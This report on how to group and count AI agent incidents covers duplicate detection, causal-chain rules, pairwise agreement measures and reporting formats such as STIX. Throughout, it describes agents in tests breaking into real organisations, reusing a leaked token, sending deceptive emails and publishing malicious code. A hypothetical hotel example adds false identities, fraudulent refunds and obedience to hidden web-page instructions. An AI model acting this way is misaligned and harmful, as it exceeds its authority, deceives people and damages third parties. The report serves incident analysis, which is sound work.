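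Norén, Orre, Bate and Edwards tested the method in *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2007). When a report was known to have a duplicate, the software ranked that duplicate first in 94.7 per cent of cases. Deciding whether two reports were duplicates was much harder. The software found 63 per cent of the true duplicates, and 71 per cent of the pairs it flagged were correct, so for every 100 true duplicates it would miss 37 and wrongly flag about 26 other pairs.

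Performance also varied between countries. Tregunno and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, had national centres check the software's suspected duplicates. In the UK, 86 per cent were confirmed or likely duplicates, compared with 64 per cent in Denmark and 33 per cent in Spain. Fewer than 10 per cent in each country were entirely unrelated, so more than half of the Spanish ones were reports of different cases that were connected in some other way. The software was quite good at finding connected reports but couldn't always distinguish reports of one case from reports of several, as editors of AI incidents also have to do.

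Despite these errors, the software was useful. Of the confirmed duplicates, 60 per cent in the UK and 89 per cent in Spain were new to the national centres, even though the centres already had their own routine checks. The software works well for choosing pairs for a person to review, but less well for merging records automatically.

### Place, time and copies of one model

Place is central to the terrorism database but means little for software. AISI's agents worked on test machines, sent messages to people who could have been anywhere and used GitHub, whose servers are elsewhere. An analyst would get different groups depending on which of these they chose as the location. A shared account is a better substitute for a shared place. For example, the GitHub account that Mythos 5 exposed connects runs by models from two developers. GitHub as a whole is much too large to treat as one place,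 since two otherwise unrelated agents might both use it on the same day.

Time is more useful, but mostly for establishing the order of events. A long gap between two human attacks suggests that they were separate. But agents can leave credentials or instructions that still work weeks later, and an agent that finds them can continue at once, as in OpenAI's research environment on 19 July 2026. A 72-hour rule would separate that episode from the Hugging Face attack, while a rule based on what the later agents used would connect them. Many agents may also act within the same minute without affecting one another.

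Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of coordination among AI agents than among people. When four groups of men hijack planes on the same morning, a shared plan is by far the best explanation. Four runs of one model can behave alike without any contact, as the four Claude Opus 4.7 runs apparently did when they broke into the same company. A matching program like the one in Uppsala might mistake public summaries of these runs for four reports of one run, because the fields that usually identify a duplicate would be the same for every run.

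But copies of a model have more in common than two human attackers do. Two members of a terrorist group may share training and orders, but they have separate minds, and one may refuse. Copies of a model start with the same weights and often the same prompt, so a flaw that affects one run may be present in all of them. The terrorism database would keep the runs as separate records, which preserves what each one did but does not make them independent.

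Complete logs give investigators of AI agents a large advantage over seismologists, who have to infer from distance and time which earthquake triggered which. An investigator with these logs can often see that one run exposed a token and another used it, and can link the two directly without choosing a window. Outside researchers without the logs, like seismologists, have to infer the links, in their case from dates, targets and similar behaviour.

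## How can connected agent actions be grouped, and how should the grouping be reported?

An analyst who has agents' logs can link each action to the earlier ones it depended on, then apply a rule to group the linked actions into incidents. Different rules give different totals, so the analyst has to publish the rule and enough detail for others to recount. When only news articles and company statements are available, software can match those that describe the same incident by comparing their text, but it still makes many mistakes.

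### From log entries to totals

The work has six steps:

1. Define an action before reading the logs.
2. Record each action's run, agent, time, target, accounts and apparent cause.
3. Draw a link between two actions wherever the records show a connection, and note what kind of connection it is.
4. Group the linked actions under a stated rule.
5. Ask a second person to review the doubtful links.
6. Publish the counts at every level, together with the rule.

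The definition of an action affects every later figure. OpenAI (2026) described the two actions that AISI attributed to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, the agent reused a leaked GitHub token, tried account-recovery and request-limit workarounds, and registered with two kinds of outside network service. In the second, it used a tunnelling service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. An analyst who counted each step separately would find at least six actions instead of two, which would raise AISI's total from 19 to at least 23 even without splitting any of the other 17.

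An action can be defined as a step, successful or not, that an agent directs at something outside its own workspace. Repeated steps of the same kind, in the same run and against the same target, would count as one action with a quantity. The 145 code repositories from one of AISI's runs would then be one action with a quantity of 145, and readers could still count the repositories if they preferred.

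Some fields will be uncertain, particularly the time. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents compared, they had no start date for the harm and used the date on the database record instead. Their codebook allows a start date of "no later than" a given day, which is more honest than guessing an exact date. It also requires the language model that codes the filings to copy the words that support each label, and the label is void if those words are not in the filing. An analyst can likewise attach the log line that shows each link.

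Reviewers also have to decide how to treat doubtful links. In AISI's central run, the agent left a fake bot message for the next AI agent to read, according to the diagram that Willison reproduces. The message is evidence that the agent tried to influence other runs, but it connects two runs only if another agent read it and acted on it. A reviewer who can't tell whether that happened should mark the link as doubtful, and the analyst should calculate the total with and without the link.

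### Twelve actions in four runs

Suppose a travel agency asks an AI agent to recover deposits from hotels and runs it once a day from Monday to Thursday. The logs show twelve unauthorised actions against five hotels.

| Action | Run | What the agent did | Target | Earlier action it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Opened an account under a false name | Alder | – |
| 2 | 1 | Claimed a false refund through the account | Alder | 1 (account) |
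| 3 | 1 | Posted the account's password in a public note | Alder | 1 (account) |
| 4 | 2 | Found the password and downloaded a receipt | Alder | 3 (password) |
| 5 | 2 | Sent an altered copy of the receipt | Birch | 4 (receipt) |
| 6 | 2 | Sent another altered copy | Cedar | 4 (receipt) |
| 7 | 3 | Opened an account under a second false name | Cedar | – |
| 8 | 3 | Sent a false legal threat from the account | Cedar | 7 (account) |
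| 9 | 3 | Sent the same threat to another hotel | Dogwood | 8 (letter) |
| 10 | 4 | Opened an account under a third false name | Elm | – |
| 11 | 4 | Claimed a false refund through the account | Elm | 10 (account) |
| 12 | 4 | Used the account to cancel a real guest's booking | Elm | 10 (account) |

The agency had left its usual ban on false names out of the instructions for runs 1 to 3. It restored the ban before run 4, but in that run the agent followed hidden instructions on a web page.

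In a graph of the log, each action is a point and each entry in the last column is a link. A connected component is a point together with every other point that can be reached from it by following links. Actions 1, 7 and 10 used nothing from earlier actions, and every other action leads back to exactly one of them, so the graph has three components. In a much larger log, software can find a component by starting at any action and following links until it finds no new actions. It can then repeat the search from an action it hasn't yet reached, until every action belongs to a component.

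These components are the groups under the causal-chain rule. The other three rules sort the same actions differently:

| Grouping rule | Groups of actions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 | 4 |
| Same victim | 1–4, 5, 6–8, 9, 10–12 | 5 |
| Same causal chain | 1–6, 7–9, 10–12 | 3 |
| Same root cause | 1–9, 10–12 | 2 |

Grouping by run is the easiest to check, because software records when each run starts and stops. But it separates action 4 from action 3, even though the agent needed the password from run 1 to do anything at Alder in run 2. The total also depends on how the operator divides the work. If the agency had given the agent one hotel per run, the same misconduct might have been counted as more incidents.

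Grouping by victim shows each hotel what happened to it. But it puts the two altered receipts in different incidents, and groups one of them with a later, unrelated episode at Cedar. The analyst also has to decide who the victims are. Action 12 harmed the guest who lost a booking as well as Elm, and counting the guest separately would raise the total to six.

The causal-chain rule groups actions when one made another possible, even across different runs and victims. It requires more evidence than the other rules. If someone had deleted the public note before the analyst saw it, runs 1 and 2 would look unconnected and the total would be four.

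Grouping by root cause is most useful to the people who have to repair the system. In this case the agency has two faults to fix, the missing ban and the agent's tendency to follow instructions on a web page. If the analyst traced both faults to a lack of monitoring, all twelve actions would become one incident, so a report that groups by root cause should name the cause.

### When one weak link joins unrelated episodes

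A repeated target can be a sign of a plan, so an analyst might also link actions that have the same target. This connects action 6 to actions 7 and 8, because all three targeted Cedar, and reduces the number of components from three to two.

Now suppose the agent used the same free email service to open the accounts in actions 7 and 10. If the analyst treats the email service as a link too, all twelve actions become one incident, an effect statisticians call chaining. Actions 1 and 12 involved different hotels, accounts and causes, but they are connected through actions 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10.

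Chaining can merge most of a large dataset into one incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports of AI incidents. Its early experiments merged reports transitively, so if report A matched report B and B matched C, all three went into one incident. This produced a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports.

Their remedy was complete linkage, under which a report can join a cluster only if it matches every report already in it. This makes sense for reports because if A and B describe the same event, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. A missing match between A and C therefore suggests that one of the other matches is wrong.

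Complete linkage works badly for actions because a causal chain normally connects some actions only indirectly. Action 6 depended on action 1 only through actions 3 and 4. Complete linkage would split the twelve actions into at least eight groups, none with more than two actions.

When grouping actions, it is better to grade the links between them by strength. A password or file that an agent created is a strong link because an unrelated agent would be unlikely to have it, while a free email service with millions of users is a weak one. The analyst can merge actions only when a strong link connects them, and list the weak links for review.

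The analyst can also check for bridges, which are links whose removal would split a component in two. Every link in the causal graph of the hotel case is a bridge, so if the analyst is wrong about the password, the total changes from three to four. If the logs also showed that the agent in run 2 had copied files from run 1, the connection between the runs would no longer depend on a single piece of evidence.

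### Grouping cases known only from documents

Without logs, a researcher first has to work out which documents describe the same event. This is record linkage, the same problem that drug-safety agencies have with duplicate reports. In the standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, each field on which two records agree adds a weight to the pair's score:

weight = log₂(m ÷ u)

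Here m is the probability that two reports agree on the field if they describe the same incident, and u is the probability that they agree if they describe different incidents. Suppose reports of the same incident name the same developer 95 per cent of the time, and reports of different incidents do so 30 per cent of the time because a few large companies dominate the news. Agreement on the developer is then worth only 1.7 points. If the figures for the victim are 80 per cent and 0.5 per cent, agreement on the victim is worth 7.3 points.

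When two records disagree on a field, the weight is log₂[(1 − m) ÷ (1 − u)]. With the same figures, disagreement subtracts 3.8 points for the developer field and 2.3 for the victim field. A different developer is stronger evidence of a separate incident than a different victim is, because articles about one attack may name different victims.

*SentinelAI* (2026) presents software for emergency services that scores two reports on how close they are in time, place and meaning, and links them if the score exceeds a threshold. In one demonstration, it linked an official weather warning to a news report because both were from the same day and the same part of San Diego County and mentioned terms such as "flood" and "rain". Reports of two separate floods in that area on one day might well have scored just as high. The software keeps the original documents, so a person who notices a wrong link can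 undo it.

Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate method because their collection was too large to compare every report with every other. A language model first extracted details from each report, such as the main actor, the AI system, the cause and the outcome. For each report, the software then searched twice, once by full text and once by the extracted details, and kept the 150 closest reports from each search. Another model estimated the probability that each candidate described the same incident, and the software grouped the accepted pairs into clusters using complete linkage.

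Zhang and colleagues did not apply this process to articles that discussed AI risks without a specific event, because such articles have too few details to match reliably.

### Measuring agreement between two groupings

Two analysts can reach the same total and still disagree about which items belong together. In the study of scheming-related posts on X, the review changed the automatic total only from 690 to 698, but wrong merges and wrong splits can cancel out in a total. A better test is to check, for each pair of items, whether both groupings put them together.

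Pairwise precision is the share of pairs of actions grouped together in the tested grouping that are also together in the reference grouping. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs grouped together in the reference grouping that are also together in the tested grouping. Low precision means the tested grouping merges too much, and low recall means it splits too much.

The twelve actions in the hotel case make 66 pairs. The causal-chain rule groups the two actions together in 21 of those pairs, with 15 pairs in the group of six and three in each of the two groups of three. The same-run rule does so in 12 pairs, all of which are among the 21. If the causal chains are the reference, grouping by run has a precision of 12/12, or 1, and a recall of 12/21, or 0.57.

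The adjusted Rand index combines both kinds of error in one number and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

adjusted Rand index = (A − E) ÷ (M − E)

A is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same group, which is 12. E is the number expected by chance, which is 21 × 12 ÷ 66, or 3.8. M is the average of 21 and 12, or 16.5. The index is therefore 0.65. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that agree no more than expected by chance score about 0.

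| Grouping compared with the causal chains | Groups | Precision | Recall | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same run | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Same victim | 5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Same root cause | 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| All actions in one group | 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Grouping by victim and grouping by root cause get the same index score to two decimal places, although one produces five incidents and the other produces two. Anyone who publishes the index should also report precision and recall, which show whether a grouping combines too many actions or too few.

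All these measures weight large groups heavily. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which makes 244,650 pairs of agents, while the four Claude Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's case make six pairs. Software that grouped the Hugging Face agents correctly but split up every other incident could still score very well.

### How accurate is automatic grouping?

Zhang and colleagues tested their software on reports from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, using the human editors' groups as the reference. On pairs of reports, its precision was 0.506, meaning that the editors had not grouped together nearly half of the pairs it matched. Its recall was 0.822.

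The paper also gives an accuracy of 96.3 per cent for the same test. The other figures imply that only about 4 per cent of the tested pairs were true matches, so a program that rejected every pair would have scored about 96.2 per cent.

The final clusters were better than expected from the pairwise precision, because under complete linkage one false match cannot join two large clusters. Zhang and colleagues scored the clusters by pairing each true incident with one cluster and measuring how much their reports overlapped. The average overlap was 0.895, where 1 is perfect.

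Even so, the software divided 351 true incidents into 476 clusters, 36 per cent too many. The 125 clusters without a partner don't enter the average directly, so the score can be good even when the total is wrong. The clusters would help a reader find articles about a particular case, but counting them would overstate the number of incidents. If the same excess applied to the whole dataset, its 54,386 clusters would represent about 40,000 incidents. However, the test used cases that editors had already documented, and the excess for ordinary news could be quite different.

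Complete linkage is also likely to split the most widely reported incidents, because it requires every pair of reports in a cluster to match. Three reports make three pairs, while ten make 45. If newspapers write more articles about each incident, the number of clusters could rise even when the number of incidents does not.

The search limit may add to this. The largest cluster has 151 reports, one more than the 150 candidates that each search returned. This could be a coincidence, since the two searches together could return up to 300, but it is worth checking whether the software left reports out of the biggest stories.

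Other incidents are lost before grouping starts. Zhang and colleagues tested the step that separates reports of specific events from general discussion and found that it recognised only 76 per cent of the event reports. It would probably still catch an incident covered by many articles, but it might miss one covered by a single article.

Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD. They merged OECD records that duplicated an incident in the other two collections. They counted each harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, together with any later lawsuits and investigations. This is much closer to the AI Incident Database's approach than to the OECD's four-day window.

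They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 100 incidents, their main coding model reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder. This is excellent agreement, but it concerns labels such as the type of risk and the organisation responsible. Two coders could agree that two records describe a privacy breach at one company and still disagree about whether it was the same breach.

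### Recounting Anthropic's break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs. In September, it added a fourth incident from a single run, so there are now seven runs to recount.

| Grouping rule | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own total | 3 | 4 |
| Same run | 6 | 7 |
| Same victim organisation | 3 | At least 4 |
| Same causal chain | 6 | 7 |
| Same root cause (misconfigured internet access) | 1 | 1 |

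Counting by causal chain gives the same totals as counting by run because each run involved one copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no evidence of coordination between agents. It therefore separates the four Opus 4.7 runs that Anthropic counted as one incident. An analyst would have to merge runs if, for example, one had used an account that another had created on the victim's system.

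The July total fitted a count of one incident per affected organisation, but the September total may not. According to Anthropic's summary of the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 "broke into third parties after being unable to abort its task". If "third parties" means two or more organisations, counting by organisation would give at least five incidents. Counting one incident per test scenario would still fit both totals.

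The total of one comes from treating the misconfiguration as the root cause. There is good reason to do so, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet. But Anthropic also wrote in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, and none of the prompts in the four incidents did. The misconfiguration and the missing explanation both contributed to every incident, so choosing either as the root cause gives a total of one.

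Grouping by the model's own mistake gives a different result, with the first three incidents forming two groups. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 and the internal research model both concluded that the internet they had reached was simulated, although the research model later reversed that conclusion and stopped.

Recounting incidents across developers is even harder. In both OpenAI's case at Irregular and the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI also wrote that related incidents at other laboratories came from the same testing environment. The two developers' models may have attacked the same site. If they did, adding up each developer's victims would count that site twice. Neither company named the site in its post.

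Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how easily a grouping can change without notice. The company mentioned its own three incidents, then described AISI's case, and in the next sentence promised an analysis of "both incidents". The word "both" makes sense only if the first three count as one.

### Recounting AISI's 19 actions

For AISI's case, the published details give an exact total under only one of the four rules.

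| Grouping rule | Total |
|---|---|
| AISI's own total | 1 |
| Same run | 10 |
| Same victim | 0, or at least 4 |
| Same causal chain | Between 1 and 8 |
| Same root cause | 1, or at least 2 |

The total by victim depends on whether a victim must have suffered harm. AISI found no real-world harm, which would make the total zero. If being a target is enough, there were at least four victims: the two maintainers who received deceptive emails, the person who tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, and GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. Code from the agents' repositories also ran in at least 53 of GitHub's containers for automated software updates, according to Chaos Labs, but GitHub designed those containers to run untrusted code, so they don't count as further victims.

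The leaked token limits how many separate causal chains there can be. One Mythos 5 run exposed the token, and agents in at least two other runs used it. One of those agents may have been GPT-5.6 Sol. If all of these runs were among the ten affected, at least three of the ten belong to one chain. The other seven could each be separate, so there are at most eight chains.

The minimum count is one, since the remaining runs may also have used the token or other things that earlier agents left behind. The central run, which included the malicious code change and emails, was apparently not the run that leaked the token. Whether the two runs were connected greatly affects the total, because the most serious actions AISI reported took place in the central run.

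Counting by root cause gives a total of one if the cause is open internet access with no stated limits on its use, which all the runs had. But that includes the 112 runs without unsanctioned actions, so the access doesn't explain why these ten went wrong. Grouping by prompt gives at least two, because some of the affected runs had a misconfigured prompt and others had workable instructions.

AISI's technical report has a summary of every case, which may narrow these ranges. A recount would be most useful as a table like the one for the hotel case, with a row for each of the 19 actions and a column for anything the agent took from an earlier action or run. AISI could replace names with codes and still show which actions were connected.

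### A reporting template

A short report can contain everything a reader needs for a recount. Here is what one might look like for Anthropic's case, based on the September figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 4 incidents, 7 runs, at least 4 organisations entered; no total for actions |
| Grouping rule | Not stated; one incident per test scenario fits |
| Exposure | About 481 million transcripts searched, with 9.2 million flagged for possible internet access |
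| Severity of harm | Worst case: credentials extracted, user data downloaded in bulk and records deleted |
| Severity of behaviour | Worst case: Mythos 5 published a malicious package despite strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Links between records | Same test supplier and a similar misconfiguration in all four; possible links to cases at other developers |
| Totals under other rules | Run: 7; causal chain: 7; victim: at least 4; root cause: 1 |
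| Log of changes | 30 July: 3 incidents, 6 runs. September: 1 incident and 1 run added. No merges or splits |

The template has two severity fields instead of a single score because the worst harm and the worst behaviour can occur in different incidents. In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, but in September, after studying the models' reasoning, it was most concerned about Mythos 5.

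METR's scores for overreach and deception cover only behaviour, but its catalogue also describes what the more serious cases involved. In five of its 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. Another reviewer can apply descriptions like these more easily than an unexplained number.

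The exposure field needs a definition of its unit. Anthropic referred to what seems to be the same material as 141,006 "runs" in July and roughly 141,000 "transcripts" in September, although a transcript in the wider search could also be a subagent's log.

The log of changes should explain why each total changed. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts with internet access, which staff found in August while preparing records for METR. The total rose because of a better search, not a new break-in, but a reader could not tell that from the numbers alone.

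Analysts should record both merges and splits. If an analyst merges incident 15 into incident 12, number 15 should remain in the record with a note that points to 12. Anyone who cited incident 15 before the merge can then still find it, and researchers can reconstruct the total as it stood on any date.

### The OECD's form and STIX

The OECD's common reporting framework has fields for part of this template, including severity, but not for the number of runs or actions or the grouping rule. OECD's *Definition of AI Incidents* says countries can tailor the framework to their own policies and laws, so a national authority could add the missing fields. Until one does, a company would have to put this information in free text, which is hard to add up across reports.

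Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a format security teams use to share data about cyber attacks, is better suited to recording the links. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 in 2021. In STIX, accounts, files, email messages and organisations are separate objects with their own IDs, and relationship objects connect them. An "observed data" object has first and last times and a quantity, so it could represent 145 repositories as a single entry.

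STIX can also hold several groupings of the same actions. Its "grouping" object lists other objects that have something in common, and one object can appear in many lists. In the hotel case, an analyst could publish five groupings by victim and three by causal chain in one file, and readers could choose which set to use. Every version of an object has a date, and an analyst could record merges and splits with the standard relationships "duplicate-of" and "derived-from".

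STIX does not fit this purpose well. In version 2.1, the incident object is only a placeholder with a name and a description, and it has no fields for harm or severity. The "campaign" object is for adversarial behaviour, so it does not suit an agent that mistook a real company for a test target. STIX also has no standard field for exposure, because security teams normally share evidence about particular attacks, not counts of the times nothing happened. Users can add such fields through extensions, but two organisations could compare their exposure figures only if they agreed on the same extension and the same unit.
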